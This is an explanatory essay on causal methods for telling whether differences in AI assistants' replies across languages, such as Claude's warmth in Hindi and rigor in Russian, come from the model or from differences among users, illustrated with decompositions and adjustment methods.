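# Separating model effects from user-population effects in studies of deployed AI assistants

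## What conversation logs show and what they leave open

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer written requests in dozens of languages, and the tone and emphasis of their replies vary with the language. Part of the evidence comes from deployment logs, the stored records of real conversations between users and an assistant in public use. When the average replies in two languages differ, the model effect is the part of the difference that remains when the request is the same and only the language changes. The user-population effect is the part that arises because different people, with different requests, use each language. Researchers can try to separate the two effects by adjusting the logs statistically. They can also send an assistant pairs of requests that match in everything except the language, a method that comes from research on discrimination.

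### Anthropic's comparison of 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) compares the replies of three Claude models in the 20 languages most common on Claude.ai, the assistant's public website. The "values" are patterns in the text of the replies, such as encouragement, accuracy or harm reduction. Anthropic does not attribute values to Claude as an agent, according to The Decoder's news article on the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

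Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations from two weeks in May 2026. Each contained a subjective task, meaning a request with no universal right answer, such as whether to take a new job or how to handle a conflict with a friend. The sample was split equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each of the 60 combinations. Because every language group has the same mix of models, a difference between Arabic and English replies cannot come from Arabic speakers choosing a warmer model more often. It could still come from differences in their requests, which equal sampling does not remove.

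To describe the replies, the researchers started from the 3,307 values that *Values in the Wild* (2025), an earlier Anthropic study, had identified in Claude's responses. They grouped values with similar meanings by hand, which left 339. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, then acted as the labeller. It marked each value as present or absent in each conversation, about 105 million marks in all, and recorded the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed. Anthropic's check on translated conversations did not fully rule out that the labeller was biased between languages.

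Comparing 339 rates across 20 languages would be unwieldy, so Anthropic used dimensionality reduction to compress values that tend to occur together into four scales. For example, replies marked "warm" are often also marked "encouraging" and "positive", and less often "rigorous" or "accurate". One scale therefore runs from warmth to rigor, and each conversation has a position on it.

| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages the study places toward each end |
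|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | accommodation, respect for preferences / responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic / English |
| Warmth vs. rigor | positive framing, encouragement / accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic / English and Russian |
| Depth vs. brevity | nuance, critical thinking / brevity, compliance | English / Arabic |
| Candor vs. execution | honesty, intellectual humility / results orientation, optimization | Dutch / Indonesian |

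Languages differed most on warmth vs. rigor and on candor vs. execution. Warmth in Hindi and Arabic meant polite language, humour and affirmation of the user's ideas and work. In English and Russian, the assistant more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. More warmth tended to come with less rigor, and more deference with less caution, but the same conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candor and execution.

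After Anthropic statistically controlled for the task, the topic and the user's values, the four axes together captured about 15% of the remaining variation between conversations. The other 85% lies in combinations of values that the axes leave out, so two languages with the same position on all four axes could still differ in many of the 339 values.

The main text reports the differences between models in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual conversations spread around the average. Opus 4.7 sits 0.24 standard deviations toward caution and Sonnet 4.6 sits 0.14 toward deference, a gap of 0.38. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time. A single conversation is therefore weak evidence of which model produced it, although the averages differ clearly.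 For languages, the main text reports the direction and rank of the differences but gives no comparable figure for their size.

With about 15,500 conversations per language, random variation would typically shift a language's average by about 0.01 standard deviations. Even a gap of 0.03 between two languages would therefore be hard to attribute to chance, provided the conversations come from many separate users. Identifying what caused the gap is harder.

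### Two explanations of the same gap

Most of the explanations Anthropic suggests would produce a model effect. Some languages have far more training data than others, and training for consistent values may work better in those languages. Professional writing may also make up a larger share of the data in one language than in another. Claude may have learned each language's conversational norms, so that a polite reply in Hindi contains more affirmation than a polite reply in Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality.

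A log contains Hindi business plans from one group of people and Russian business plans from another, so it does not provide that experiment. The two groups may differ in how finished their plans are, how confident they sound, and whether they want criticism or reassurance. The rival explanation of the gap is that the requests differ and Claude treats the same request alike in both languages.

Suppose an assistant replies warmly to 60% of messages about personal troubles and 20% of messages about work, in every language. If half of the Hindi messages and a fifth of the Russian messages concern personal troubles, and the rest concern work, 40% of the Hindi replies and 28% of the Russian replies will be warm. The log will show a gap of 12 percentage points with no model effect. Differences in topic can also hide a model effect. If the assistant replied warmly 12 percentage points more often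 in Russian to both kinds of message, the Russian figure would also be 40%, and the log would show no gap.

In this example the subject of the message is a confounder, a feature that differs between language groups and also changes the reply. An analyst who knows the subject of each message can use it as a covariate, a recorded feature of a conversation that an analysis holds constant. Comparing Hindi messages about work only with Russian messages about work, and doing the same for personal troubles, removes the false gap and reveals the hidden one. Anthropic did something similar with task, topic and user-expressed values, and so describes its finding as holding for "the same kind of request".

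Conversations can be sorted into kinds only as finely as the labels allow. Anthropic names age, profession and geographic region as features that might also shape the replies, either because users mention them or because they show in topic, tone and style. Users' values could plausibly shape the replies too. *Values in the Wild* found that when users express values, Claude's replies often express closely related ones, which repeat, complement or sometimes oppose the user's. A population that writes more affectionately or more combatively would therefore get different replies from the same model, and a label such as "seeks reassurance" records only part of that difference.

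### How much user populations differ

The second explanation matters because people in different places use assistants differently. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) show this in *How People Use ChatGPT*, for which they collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. They recruited participants through Clickworker, a platform for paid online micro-work, and asked for each person's age and gender. Outside researchers use donated histories like these because the companies mostly publish summary statistics and keep the conversations private. Access has begun to widen, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

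The participants and the topics they discussed differed between countries. In India, 77% of participants were men and the median age was 25, while in Brazil 45% were men and the median age was 32. Finance and earning money made up 17.7% of conversations in India and 3.3% in Nigeria. Health made up 17.3% in Brazil and 10.1% in India. Translation between Urdu and English was the most common topic in Pakistan, at 7.2%. Self-reflection and emotional conversation made up 5.5% in Brazil but was not among the top 15 topics in any other country.

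Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that they used a convenience sample, so they cannot tell whether these contrasts reflect the countries or only the people Clickworker reached. This would be a serious weakness in a survey of national habits, but it matters less here because the users in a deployment log also select themselves. A difference in who uses the assistant can change the average reply, whatever caused that difference.

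The same data show that language and subject are linked even within one country. The researchers sorted conversations into requests for information, requests for a task, and expressions of feelings or reflections. They then measured how often each type took place in the country's dominant language, taken as Portuguese for Brazil and English for the other three countries.

| Country | Task requests in the dominant language | Expressive conversations in the dominant language |
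|---|---|---|
| India | 88.6% | 68.7% |
| Nigeria | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Brazil | 85.2% | 76.3% |
| Pakistan | 86.7% | 73.9% |

In India, expressive conversations were nearly three times as likely as task requests to be in a language other than English. An assistant that responds more warmly to a user who says they are lonely than to one who asks for a résumé would therefore seem warmer in this sample's non-English conversations, even if language had no effect on its warmth.

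Topic accounts for most of the difference in language use between expressive and other conversations. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared conversations on the same topic, the median difference shrank to 0.8 percentage points. This supports holding topic constant, as Anthropic's study does. But the difference remained large for some topics. Among casual greetings in Nigeria, 50.6% of expressive conversations were in English, compared with 90.2% of the others. For emotional struggles and self-worth in India, the figures were 70.8% and 80.7%. Holding topic constant would not remove these differences, which occur in conversations where one would expect warmth to vary most. The measurements are rough because the language-detection software often misidentifies Hindi and Urdu written in Latin letters, and human readers confirmed only about a third of the conversations that the classifier had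 marked as expressive.

Grouping conversations by language is also different from grouping them by country. India accounted for 5.8% of Claude.ai use in November 2025, second only to the United States, according to Anthropic's *India Country Brief* (2026). If Indian users of Claude resemble the ChatGPT users in the donated histories, most of their conversations are in English. The Hindi conversations in a log would then be the minority of Indian conversations in which the user preferred Hindi, while the English ones would come from Indians, Americans, Nigerians and everyone else who writes in English. Comparing the two languages would therefore mean comparing a fairly specific group of users and occasions with a very broad one.

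Claude's users vary by country too. In the January report of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that use for coursework is highest in the countries with the lowest income per person, while rich countries have the highest rates of personal use. In an earlier report, from September 2025, Anthropic found that users in Brazil turned to Claude for translation and language learning about six times more than the global average. The share of each use also differs between assistants. Work is the most common use of Claude, but in the donated ChatGPT histories it made up about a fifth of conversations, and personal use was the majority in all four countries. Because assistants attract different users, a study of Claude needs data on Claude's users.

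These user populations also change over time. Among 449 long-term users in the four-country study, the share of expressive conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, typically 20 months apart. If speakers of one language adopted an assistant late, replies in that language could differ for a while simply because its users are newer to the assistant. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cannot tell whether people learned to disclose more or whether newer models led them to do so, so model effects are hard to separate from user effects over time as well as across languages.

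### Why the source of the gap matters

Anthropic presents its measurement as a first step toward deciding whether the differences are reasonable variation or "should be addressed in training". That decision depends on how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from its users. If the warmth in Hindi is a model effect, a founder who writes in Hindi gets a more favorable assessment than one who submits the same plan in Russian, and may put money into a weak business. The developer can act on this, for example by tracing the difference to particular training data or by adjusting the assistant's character training. Some model effects would still be welcome, such as courtesy that Hindi speakers expect but Russian speakers would find excessive. Anthropic says it does not know how much of the variation users want.

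If the warmth is a user-population effect, the two founders would receive equivalent feedback, and the averages differ because people writing in Hindi more often make requests that call for encouragement. There may then be nothing to correct. Training the model until the averages matched would make replies in Hindi colder than replies to the same requests in Russian, creating the unequal treatment that the training was meant to remove.

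## What "the effect of language" can mean

The claim that an assistant is warmer in Hindi than in Russian can refer to several quantities, which may differ in size and even in direction. A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on quantitative method, argues for stating the estimand in terms that exist outside any statistical model. In the example of the two founders with the same business plan, this means deciding which requests to compare, whether to score one reply or a whole conversation, and how to average the results.

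### The reply a request would have received

Many statisticians define a causal effect by comparing two outcomes for the same unit, one under each condition. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) explains this "potential outcomes" framework before criticizing how researchers apply it to race. Here the unit is a request, meaning what one user wants in one situation at the moment of writing. A warm reply scores 1 and any other reply scores 0. Let Y(A) be the score if the request is written in language A, and Y(B) the score if it is written in language B. The effect of language on that request is Y(A) − Y(B), and the average effect is the mean of these differences over many requests.

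A log contains only one of the two replies. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It is severe in studies of people, because an employer who has read one version of an application cannot then read the other with no memory of the first. With an assistant, however, a researcher can send the other version in a fresh conversation, unaffected by the first. An assistant's replies are partly random, so the same message may get a warm reply once and a cool one the next time. It therefore makes sense to treat Y(A) as the probability of a warm reply.

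The comparison also has to keep everything before the message the same. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) asks how ridership on Washington's Metro would have changed if Hillary Clinton had taken office in January 2017 instead of Donald Trump. Much of the campaign would have had to go differently first, so the question is not about the inauguration alone. Asking what would have happened if a founder had grown up speaking Hindi has the same problem, because a different upbringing would probably have led to a different business plan. The model effect concerns the language of the message, whoever wrote it, so the relevant question is what would have happened if this message had arrived in Hindi, which changes nothing before the message is sent.

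### Four estimands

The simplest estimand is the raw gap, which is the average score of logged replies in language A minus the average in language B. It requires no counterfactual, but it mixes the model effect with the user-population effect. It is still the right quantity for someone who wants to know what replies users of each language typically receive.

The first-request gap holds the opening message fixed. For each request in a chosen set, the researcher computes Y(A) − Y(B) for the assistant's first reply, then averages the differences. Of the four estimands, this one is closest to the model effect, and it matches Anthropic's business-plan example.

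Users usually write back, however, and what they write depends on the reply they got. To measure the whole-conversation gap, researchers start from the same request in each language, let the user react, and score everything the assistant writes. Suppose the first reply is warm 50% of the time in language A and 40% in language B. Suppose also that people open up after a warm reply, so that in both languages the second reply is warm 70% of the time after a warm first reply and 30% of the time otherwise. The second reply will then be warm 50% of the time in A and 46% in B. This gap of 4 percentage points comes from the first turn, since the model treats identical histories alike at the second. The size of the gap also depends on which users' reactions are included. If users of A open up more readily than users of B, the gap will be wider, and part of it will come from the users.

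A researcher can study the effect of language on a later reply without including its effect on the earlier exchanges. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) considers a police officer who decides whether to arrest someone and a prosecutor who then reads the report and decides whether to bring charges. The arrest comes after the officer perceives the person's race but before the prosecutor does. The paper can therefore define the effect of race on charging among people already arrested, even if the arrests were discriminatory. Similarly, a researcher could take the first three exchanges of a conversation as given and ask how the fourth reply would differ if the whole text so far had arrived in the other language.

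Anthropic's labeller scored whole conversations rather than first replies, so the reported differences are closer to a whole-conversation gap than to the gap in the business-plan example.

The remaining estimand, the weighted gap, is the difference between the languages for each kind of request, averaged over a stated mix of requests. Suppose the rate of warm replies is 0.80 in A and 0.60 in B for advice requests, and 0.40 in both for feedback requests. If 60% of requests in A and 30% in B ask for advice, the weighted gap is 0.12 with A's mix, 0.06 with B's, and 0.10 with an even mix.

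Weighting by A's mix shows how A's users would have fared had they written the same requests in B. An even mix suits a developer who wants to compare successive versions of a model while its user base changes. But what counts as even depends on how requests are categorized. If the researcher splits feedback into essays and business plans and gives each of the three resulting categories a third of the weight, the gap falls to 0.07, although no reply has changed. Anthropic sampled equally from 20 languages, so the mix of requests in its pooled sample is the unweighted average of the 20 languages' mixes, which differs from the mix on Claude.ai as a whole.

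### Splitting the raw gap

In 1955, the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing a difference between two rates into parts. Demographers had been asking, for instance, how much of the difference between two places' death rates came from the ages of their residents. In 1973, the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published regression versions of the idea to study wages. According to *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025), neither knew of Kitagawa's work. The joint name, the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, became common only after 2020.

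Let pA(k) be the share of requests in language A that are of kind k, and rA(k) the rate of warm replies to them, with pB(k) and rB(k) for language B. Then:

raw gap = Σ [pA(k) − pB(k)] × [rA(k) + rB(k)] / 2 + Σ [pA(k) + pB(k)] / 2 × [rA(k) − rB(k)]

Both sums run over all kinds of request. The left sum is the composition component, which arises because users of the two languages ask for different things. The right sum arises because requests of the same kind get different replies. In the following example, the assistant is 0.10 warmer in A for both kinds of request, and users of A ask for advice twice as often.

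| Kind of request | Share in A | Share in B | Warm replies in A | Warm replies in B | Composition | Different treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.225 | 0.045 |
| Feedback | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.105 | 0.055 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The raw gap is 0.64 − 0.42 = 0.22, of which 0.12 comes from composition and 0.10 from different treatment of the same kind of request. The composition entry for feedback is negative because users of A make fewer feedback requests. The totals matter, but the entries for single rows mean little on their own.

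The formula uses the average of the two languages as its standard. Any other standard would give the same split in this example because the difference in warmth is the same for both kinds of request, which is unusual. In the earlier case, the assistant is warmer in A by 0.20 for advice and equally warm in both languages for feedback, which makes the raw gap 0.18. With A's rates as the standard for composition, 0.12 of the gap is composition and 0.06 is different treatment. With B's rates the two figures are reversed, and with average weights each component is 0.09. Kitagawa's three-component version separates the disputed part as an interaction, so composition, different treatment and the interaction are 0.06 each. A report that "two thirds of the gap comes from users" may therefore reflect only the choice of standard, and researchers should say which one they used.

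Kitagawa's version needs only shares and rates, not individual records. If an AI company published these for each language, outsiders could do the calculation without seeing any conversations. The regression version is more general because it can also handle outcomes such as a position on a warmth scale and covariates such as message length. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the two versions give identical results when the outcome is yes-or-no, every covariate is categorical, and the analyst fits an ordinary linear regression to each group.

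Neither version establishes a cause. The 0.10 is a model effect only if the requests within each kind are alike across languages. If the business plans in B are weaker, some of the 0.10 comes from the plans. In *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, Yu and Elwert (2023) point out that the classic decomposition is not designed to answer causal questions, and they rebuild it from potential outcomes. They compare the children of richer and poorer parents, who graduate from college at different rates, and the cause they study is graduation. For assistants, the groups would be users of A and B, and the cause would be asking for advice instead of feedback.

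In the example, asking for advice raises the rate of warm replies by 0.40 in each language. If users of B asked for advice as often as users of A, their average would rise by 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, which is the composition component. This reading assumes that, within each language and after adjustment for recorded features, people who ask for advice do not differ from the others in ways that also affect warmth. Yu and Elwert add a component that earlier decompositions lacked. Users of one language may ask for advice mainly on matters where doing so gets a much warmer reply than asking for feedback would, while users of the other ask for advice regardless of the matter. This difference alone can create a gap, even if both groups ask for advice equally often and the average effect of asking is the same in both languages.

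This approach treats language only as a label for two groups, so it doesn't require defining what it would mean to change a user's language. The drawback is that the remaining 0.10, which the founders' question is about, has no causal interpretation.

### Comparing models and comparing languages

Anthropic's comparison of models places Sonnet 4.6 about 0.17 standard deviations toward warmth and Opus 4.6 about 0.10 toward rigor. People choose their models, so the gap could come from different users. To check, a researcher with access to the logs can send a user's first message unchanged to both models. This gives both potential outcomes for the same text and removes differences between the two models' users. The method works only for the first message, because the user wrote the second in response to one model's reply.

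Comparing a model's responses to the same message in two languages requires translating the message, so the comparison includes any differences the translation introduces. If the Hindi version is slightly more polite than the English original, and the model replies more warmly to politeness, the measured effect of language will include the effect of the translator's wording. A replay study, which sends logged messages to a model again with one feature changed, is therefore simpler for comparing models than for comparing languages. The average effect may also depend on whether the study translates English messages into Hindi or Hindi messages into English, because the two groups of users may make different requests.

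### Whether a language can be a cause

Some scholars doubt that a comparison like this has a definite meaning. Their argument is about race, and it has an older and a newer form. The older form rests on a slogan of the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, "no causation without manipulation". On this view, race cannot be a cause in the statistical sense because nobody can change a person's race just before an employer reads the application. The argument applies only weakly to the language of a message, because any bilingual writer can choose which language to use.

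Kohler-Hausmann considers the practical obstacle beside the point even for race, because experimenters can change the name on an application. The deeper difficulty, on this account, is that signs of race affect how people interpret everything else about a candidate. Two applications that differ only in the name then no longer describe otherwise identical people. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out this objection as a series of premises before answering it. Restated for language, it runs as follows:

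1. A model effect exists only if the language of a request causes a difference in the reply.
2. Language can be a cause only if one can change it without also changing other features of the request that matter to the reply.
3. Some of those features are part of what writing in a language consists of, so changing the language changes them as well.
4. Therefore a causal analysis cannot represent a model effect.

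Hindi grammar supports premise 3. In English, "I want to know whether you like my plan" doesn't show the writer's gender or how formally the writer addresses the assistant. A common Hindi translation of "I want to know" ends in *chahta hoon* if the writer is a man and *chahti hoon* if the writer is a woman. "You" becomes *aap*, *tum* or *tu*, in order of increasing familiarity. A translator can avoid some of these choices by rephrasing, but that changes the message in another way.

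A request can mean different things in two languages even when the words correspond. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick, sometimes in a pointed hat and sometimes in a flat one. The hat might convey only a single fact about the woman, so that observers see the same act both times, or it might change how they understand the whole scene, so that they see a witch casting a spell when the hat is pointed and a woman talking to herself when it is flat. Similarly, a blunt request for criticism might be ordinary in one language and startling in another.

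Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, accept that race has many parts and propose to study them separately. A researcher could do this with language by keeping a message in Hindi and changing only *aap* to *tum*, or only the script. Kohler-Hausmann objects that changing one part may alter how the parts fit together. For example, if an experiment sent employers in a city a large number of applications from men called Jamal, the employers might revise what they think the name indicates. This problem hardly arises with an assistant, whose parameters stay fixed while a researcher tests it. A greater limitation is that the effects of the separate parts need not add up to the effect of writing in Hindi.

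Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, focus on the decision-maker's perception of a trait instead of the trait itself. The experimenter does not need to change anyone's race, only the information that the employer or prosecutor receives. Treatment then begins at the moment of perception, and anything earlier counts as background. The approach suits assistants well because a model receives information about the user only through text and any files or account information that come with it. A researcher who sends two texts therefore controls every difference between them.

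Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this leaves open what the perception contains. Suppose the model takes a message in Hindi as a sign that the founder lives in India and has little capital, and adjusts its feedback accordingly. If that inference is part of perceiving Hindi, a study that states the founder's location and capital in both versions of the message removes part of the effect. If the inference is a separate influence, a study that omits those details is confounded. Either design can be reasonable, but they estimate different quantities. Choosing between them requires a judgment, which statistics cannot provide, about which founders deserve the same feedback.

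Mossé and colleagues agree that the appeal to perception only moves the difficulty from race to the perception of race, which is just as entangled with other features. Their answer rejects an assumption behind premise 2, that every relevant variable belongs in one model at one level of detail. They describe a bird trained to peck at red objects. An experimenter cannot turn an object from red to blue without also changing its shade, say from crimson to cyan. The bird still pecks because the object is red, provided it responds alike to every shade of red. "Red" is a summary of many shades, and changing the shade is how one changes the color.

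On this view, "in Hindi" summarizes many possible wordings, and one changes the language by changing the wording. The summary is a useful cause if all reasonable wordings have nearly the same effect, a condition that Mossé and colleagues call approximate causal consistency. A researcher can easily test this on an assistant by sending several competent Hindi versions of one English request, with different pronouns and degrees of politeness, and comparing the replies. If every version gets a reply that is warmer than the English one by about the same amount, it makes sense to speak of the effect of Hindi. If the *tum* versions get much warmer replies and the *aap* versions do not, the effect comes from the form of address, and averaging across the versions would hide that.

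This seems the better position, because Premise 2, taken strictly, would also rule out the claim that the bird pecks because of the color. But the objection does show that "the effect of language" is incomplete until a study specifies which wordings count as the same request. Mossé and colleagues do not claim that race or any other category meets their condition. *Causal agnosticism about race* defends the more cautious view that it is reasonable to withhold judgment on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causes are often not met. With an assistant, a researcher can check many of these conditions for each request.

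The abstraction approach also separates two questions that are easy to confuse. Mossé and colleagues ask why a child may not watch *Game of Thrones*. One can ask what would happen if she were an adult, or if the norms of childhood were different. For assistants, the first question is whether a request would get a warmer reply in Hindi. The second is whether Hindi replies would still be warm if the model had learned different conversational norms for Hindi. Researchers can answer the first by sending paired messages, but the second, which matters for Anthropic's suggestions about training data, would require a model trained differently.

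### A request with no natural equivalent

Suppose a user writes in Hindi, "I've quarrelled with my brother. Say *tum* to me, not *aap*, and tell me what to do." English has only "you" for both pronouns, but in Hindi the user is asking to be on familiar terms with the assistant, which is directly relevant to warmth.

A literal English version would keep the sentence about *tum* and *aap*. An assistant replying in English cannot comply with it, and may explain Hindi pronouns instead of discussing the brother. Hardly anyone would send such a message in English. Mossé and colleagues describe the same problem in tests of hiring, where a résumé with the name changed from "Greg" to "Jamal" may describe a very unusual group of Black applicants, or an empty one. They rule out comparisons with an empty group but allow comparisons with an unusual one if there is reason to think that both groups deserve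 similar treatment.

A freer translation would be "You can drop the formality with me." The assistant can act on that, but the same English sentence could also translate other Hindi requests that don't mention pronouns and may imply a different degree of closeness.

Premise 3 is plainly true for this message, because no English wording keeps the form of address fixed. Greiner and Rubin's approach still gives a well-defined result, the difference between the replies to two particular texts. But calling that difference an effect of language assumes that the texts make the same request, which is the point in dispute. Following the abstraction approach, a researcher can test several free versions. If they all lead to about the same gap, the researcher can report it as the effect for people who ask the assistant to be informal. If the gap depends on the version, there is no single effect to report,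 and agnosticism is the right response for this request.

The decomposition fails here for a related reason. If nobody makes this kind of request in English, the English rate of warm replies to it is zero divided by zero, so the formula has no value. An analyst can get a number by classifying these requests as "family conflict", but this assumes that they resemble the other messages in that category. It is more honest to leave them out of the first-request gap and report how common they are. If they make up 5% of the Hindi log, the estimate covers only the other 95%, while the raw gap still covers the whole log.

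## Adjusting logs for differences between users

Statistical adjustment estimates the weighted gap by comparing logged conversations that share every recorded feature except the language. Suppose a log holds 1,000 conversations in each of two languages, with the shares and rates that earlier split a raw gap of 0.22 into 0.12 from composition and 0.10 from different treatment:

| Kind of request | Conversations in A | Warm replies in A | Conversations in B | Warm replies in B |
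|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 600 | 480 (0.80) | 300 | 210 (0.70) |
| Feedback | 400 | 160 (0.40) | 700 | 210 (0.30) |
| All | 1,000 | 640 (0.64) | 1,000 | 420 (0.42) |

The analyst knows which requests ask for advice and wants to remove the part of the gap caused by A's users asking for it more often. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) reviews the main ways of doing this and studies that have applied them to text.

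### Comparing like with like

Stratification, the simplest method, calculates the weighted gap directly, weighting the difference within each kind by that kind's share of the whole log. Both differences are 0.10 here, so the weighted average is too. Gaebler and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of 0.022, which makes the 95% confidence interval roughly 0.06 to 0.14. Stratification works poorly when the analyst sorts by many features at once. Twenty yes-or-no features define more than a million groups, most of which would contain no conversations or conversations in only one language.

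Regression can adjust for many features at once because it assumes a formula for how they combine. In a linear version, the rate of warm replies is b₀, plus b₁ if the language is A, plus b₂ if the request asks for advice. Fitting this formula to the log gives b₀ = 0.30, b₁ = 0.10 and b₂ = 0.40, where b₁ is the adjusted gap between the languages. The formula assumes that this gap is the same for every kind of request. In the earlier case where the assistant was 0.20 warmer in A for advice and equally warm for feedback, b₁ would be 0.088, an average of the two gaps with weights the analyst did not choose. A more flexible regression lets the gap vary by kind of request. The analyst uses it to predict the rate of warm replies for each conversation under each language, and then averages the differences.

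Matching pairs each conversation in A with one or more similar conversations in B and uses their replies to estimate the reply that A's user would have received in B. The analyst has to decide how to measure similarity, how close is close enough, and whether a conversation in B can be used more than once. If each can be used only once, only 300 of A's 600 advice conversations can be matched, and the result describes a mix with fewer advice requests than A's users make. An advantage of matching is that people can read the pairs and judge whether they are alike.

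Weighting uses the propensity score, here the probability that a conversation with given features is in language A. The score is 600/900 = 0.67 for advice and 400/1,100 = 0.36 for feedback. Each conversation in A counts 1/score times and each one in B counts 1/(1 − score) times, so an advice conversation counts 1.5 times in A and 3 times in B. After weighting, both languages have the same mix of requests, and the rate of warm replies is 0.58 in A and 0.48 in B. Weighting becomes unreliable when a kind of request is rare in one language. If B had 3 advice conversations instead of 300, each would count about 200 times, and the result would depend largely on three replies.

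Doubly robust estimation combines regression with weighting. Let e(x) be the propensity score for features x, and let q(A, x) and q(B, x) be the regression's predicted rates of warm replies. For each conversation with score y, the analyst calculates:

q(A, x) − q(B, x) + [y − q(A, x)] / e(x) if the conversation is in A

q(A, x) − q(B, x) − [y − q(B, x)] / (1 − e(x)) if it is in B

The estimate is the average over all conversations. Suppose the analyst leaves the kind of request out of the regression, which predicts 0.64 for everyone in A and 0.42 for everyone in B, a gap of 0.22. The weighted errors average −0.06 for A and +0.06 for B, and correcting for them reduces the estimate to 0.22 − 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.10. If the regression is correct but the propensity scores are wrong, the weighted errors average zero and the estimate is again 0.10. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too.

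All five methods give 0.10 because they hold the same feature constant. They differ in how they handle many features, small groups and gaps that vary. None can adjust for unrecorded features.

### Text as a covariate

Deployment logs contain what people wrote but usually little about who they are, so most covariates have to come from the text. Keith and colleagues describe a study in which Kiciman and others used the Twitter accounts of more than 63,000 college-age people to examine how drinking affects students' academic lives. The researchers had no demographic data, so they controlled for the words in each person's earlier posts.

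If analysts know which features of a text matter, they can measure each one with a word list or a trained classifier. Otherwise, they can use a topic model or an embedding to condense the whole text into numbers, then hold those numbers constant. A topic model describes a text as a mixture of subjects, such as 70% family and 30% money. An embedding is a longer list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

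Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen combine several of these steps in a method that Keith and colleagues summarize. In one application, they test whether an author's perceived gender affects how often other scholars cite an article in international relations. An article's subject is a confounder because it influences both readers' guesses about the author's gender and the number of citations. The researchers fit a topic model that takes perceived gender into account, then match articles whose topic proportions and propensity scores fall into the same broad ranges.

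A newer option is to have a language model write the labels, as Anthropic did for the task, the topic and the user's values. People can read these labels and check them against the conversation. The same categories apply in every language, whereas an English word list doesn't work for Hindi.

Errors in the labels can leave most of the confounding in place. Suppose the assistant replies warmly to 80% of advice requests and 40% of feedback requests in both languages, while the mix of requests stays as in the table. The raw gap is then 0.12, all of it from the difference in mix. If the labeller mislabels 20% of each kind of request, stratifying by its labels reduces the gap only to 0.08, which removes a third of the confounding.

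Keith and colleagues note that language software is less accurate for languages with little data. In a comparison of languages, the adjustment would therefore work better for some than for others. They also warn against adjusting for all available text without human checks, because nobody could then diagnose the errors. They recommend reporting how much the results change when the text is prepared differently, since estimates can depend on how an analyst prepares it.

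A common check compares the groups before and after adjustment. In the table, the share of advice requests differs by 0.30 between the languages, or about 0.6 standard deviations, and weighting brings the difference to zero. The check covers only the features used in the adjustment.

### The assumption of no unrecorded confounders

An adjusted gap equals the model effect only under an assumption that statisticians call ignorability, or unconfoundedness. Let Z be the language of a request and X its recorded features. With Y(A) and Y(B) as before, the assumption is:

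{Y(A), Y(B)} ⟂ Z | X

The symbol ⟂ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among requests with the same". The assumption is that, among requests with the same recorded features, the language a request arrived in doesn't help predict how warm a reply it would have received in Hindi or in Russian. This fails if polish affects warmth and the business plans in Hindi requests labelled "feedback on a business plan" are on average more polished than those in Russian requests with the same label.

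Gaebler and colleagues adapt the assumption to discrimination studies, where researchers usually see only people who have already passed through an earlier decision. Their version, subset ignorability, is:

Y(z) ⟂ Z | X, M = 1

In the prosecutor example, Z is the suspect's perceived race, Y(z) is the charging decision if the perceived race is z, and M = 1 means the suspect was arrested. The condition has to hold only among arrested people. It would fail if prosecutors read witness statements that the researcher never sees and those statements were more common in cases with white suspects.

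For a log, M = 1 can mean that a conversation took place and entered the sample. The analyst then only needs to record every feature of the request that affects the reply and differs between the languages. They don't need to explain why some Hindi speakers use Claude and others don't, or why a bilingual person picked Hindi that day.

Unrecorded confounders seem easier to eliminate in studies of assistants than in studies of human decisions. A prosecutor may know about forensic evidence that is missing from the researcher's data, a limitation Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge in their own study. A language model receives no information about the user outside its input, so an analyst who held the whole input constant would have no unrecorded confounders left. Most analyses hold only a few labels constant, which can leave other differences between users uncontrolled.

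A large sample does not correct the bias from a missing feature. Gaebler and colleagues simulated arrests and charging decisions in datasets of 100,000 people, with a known amount of discrimination. When the analysis included the police report that prosecutors relied on, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time. Without the report, they contained it 1% to 30% of the time, depending on the simulation settings, and more data would have narrowed them around the wrong value.

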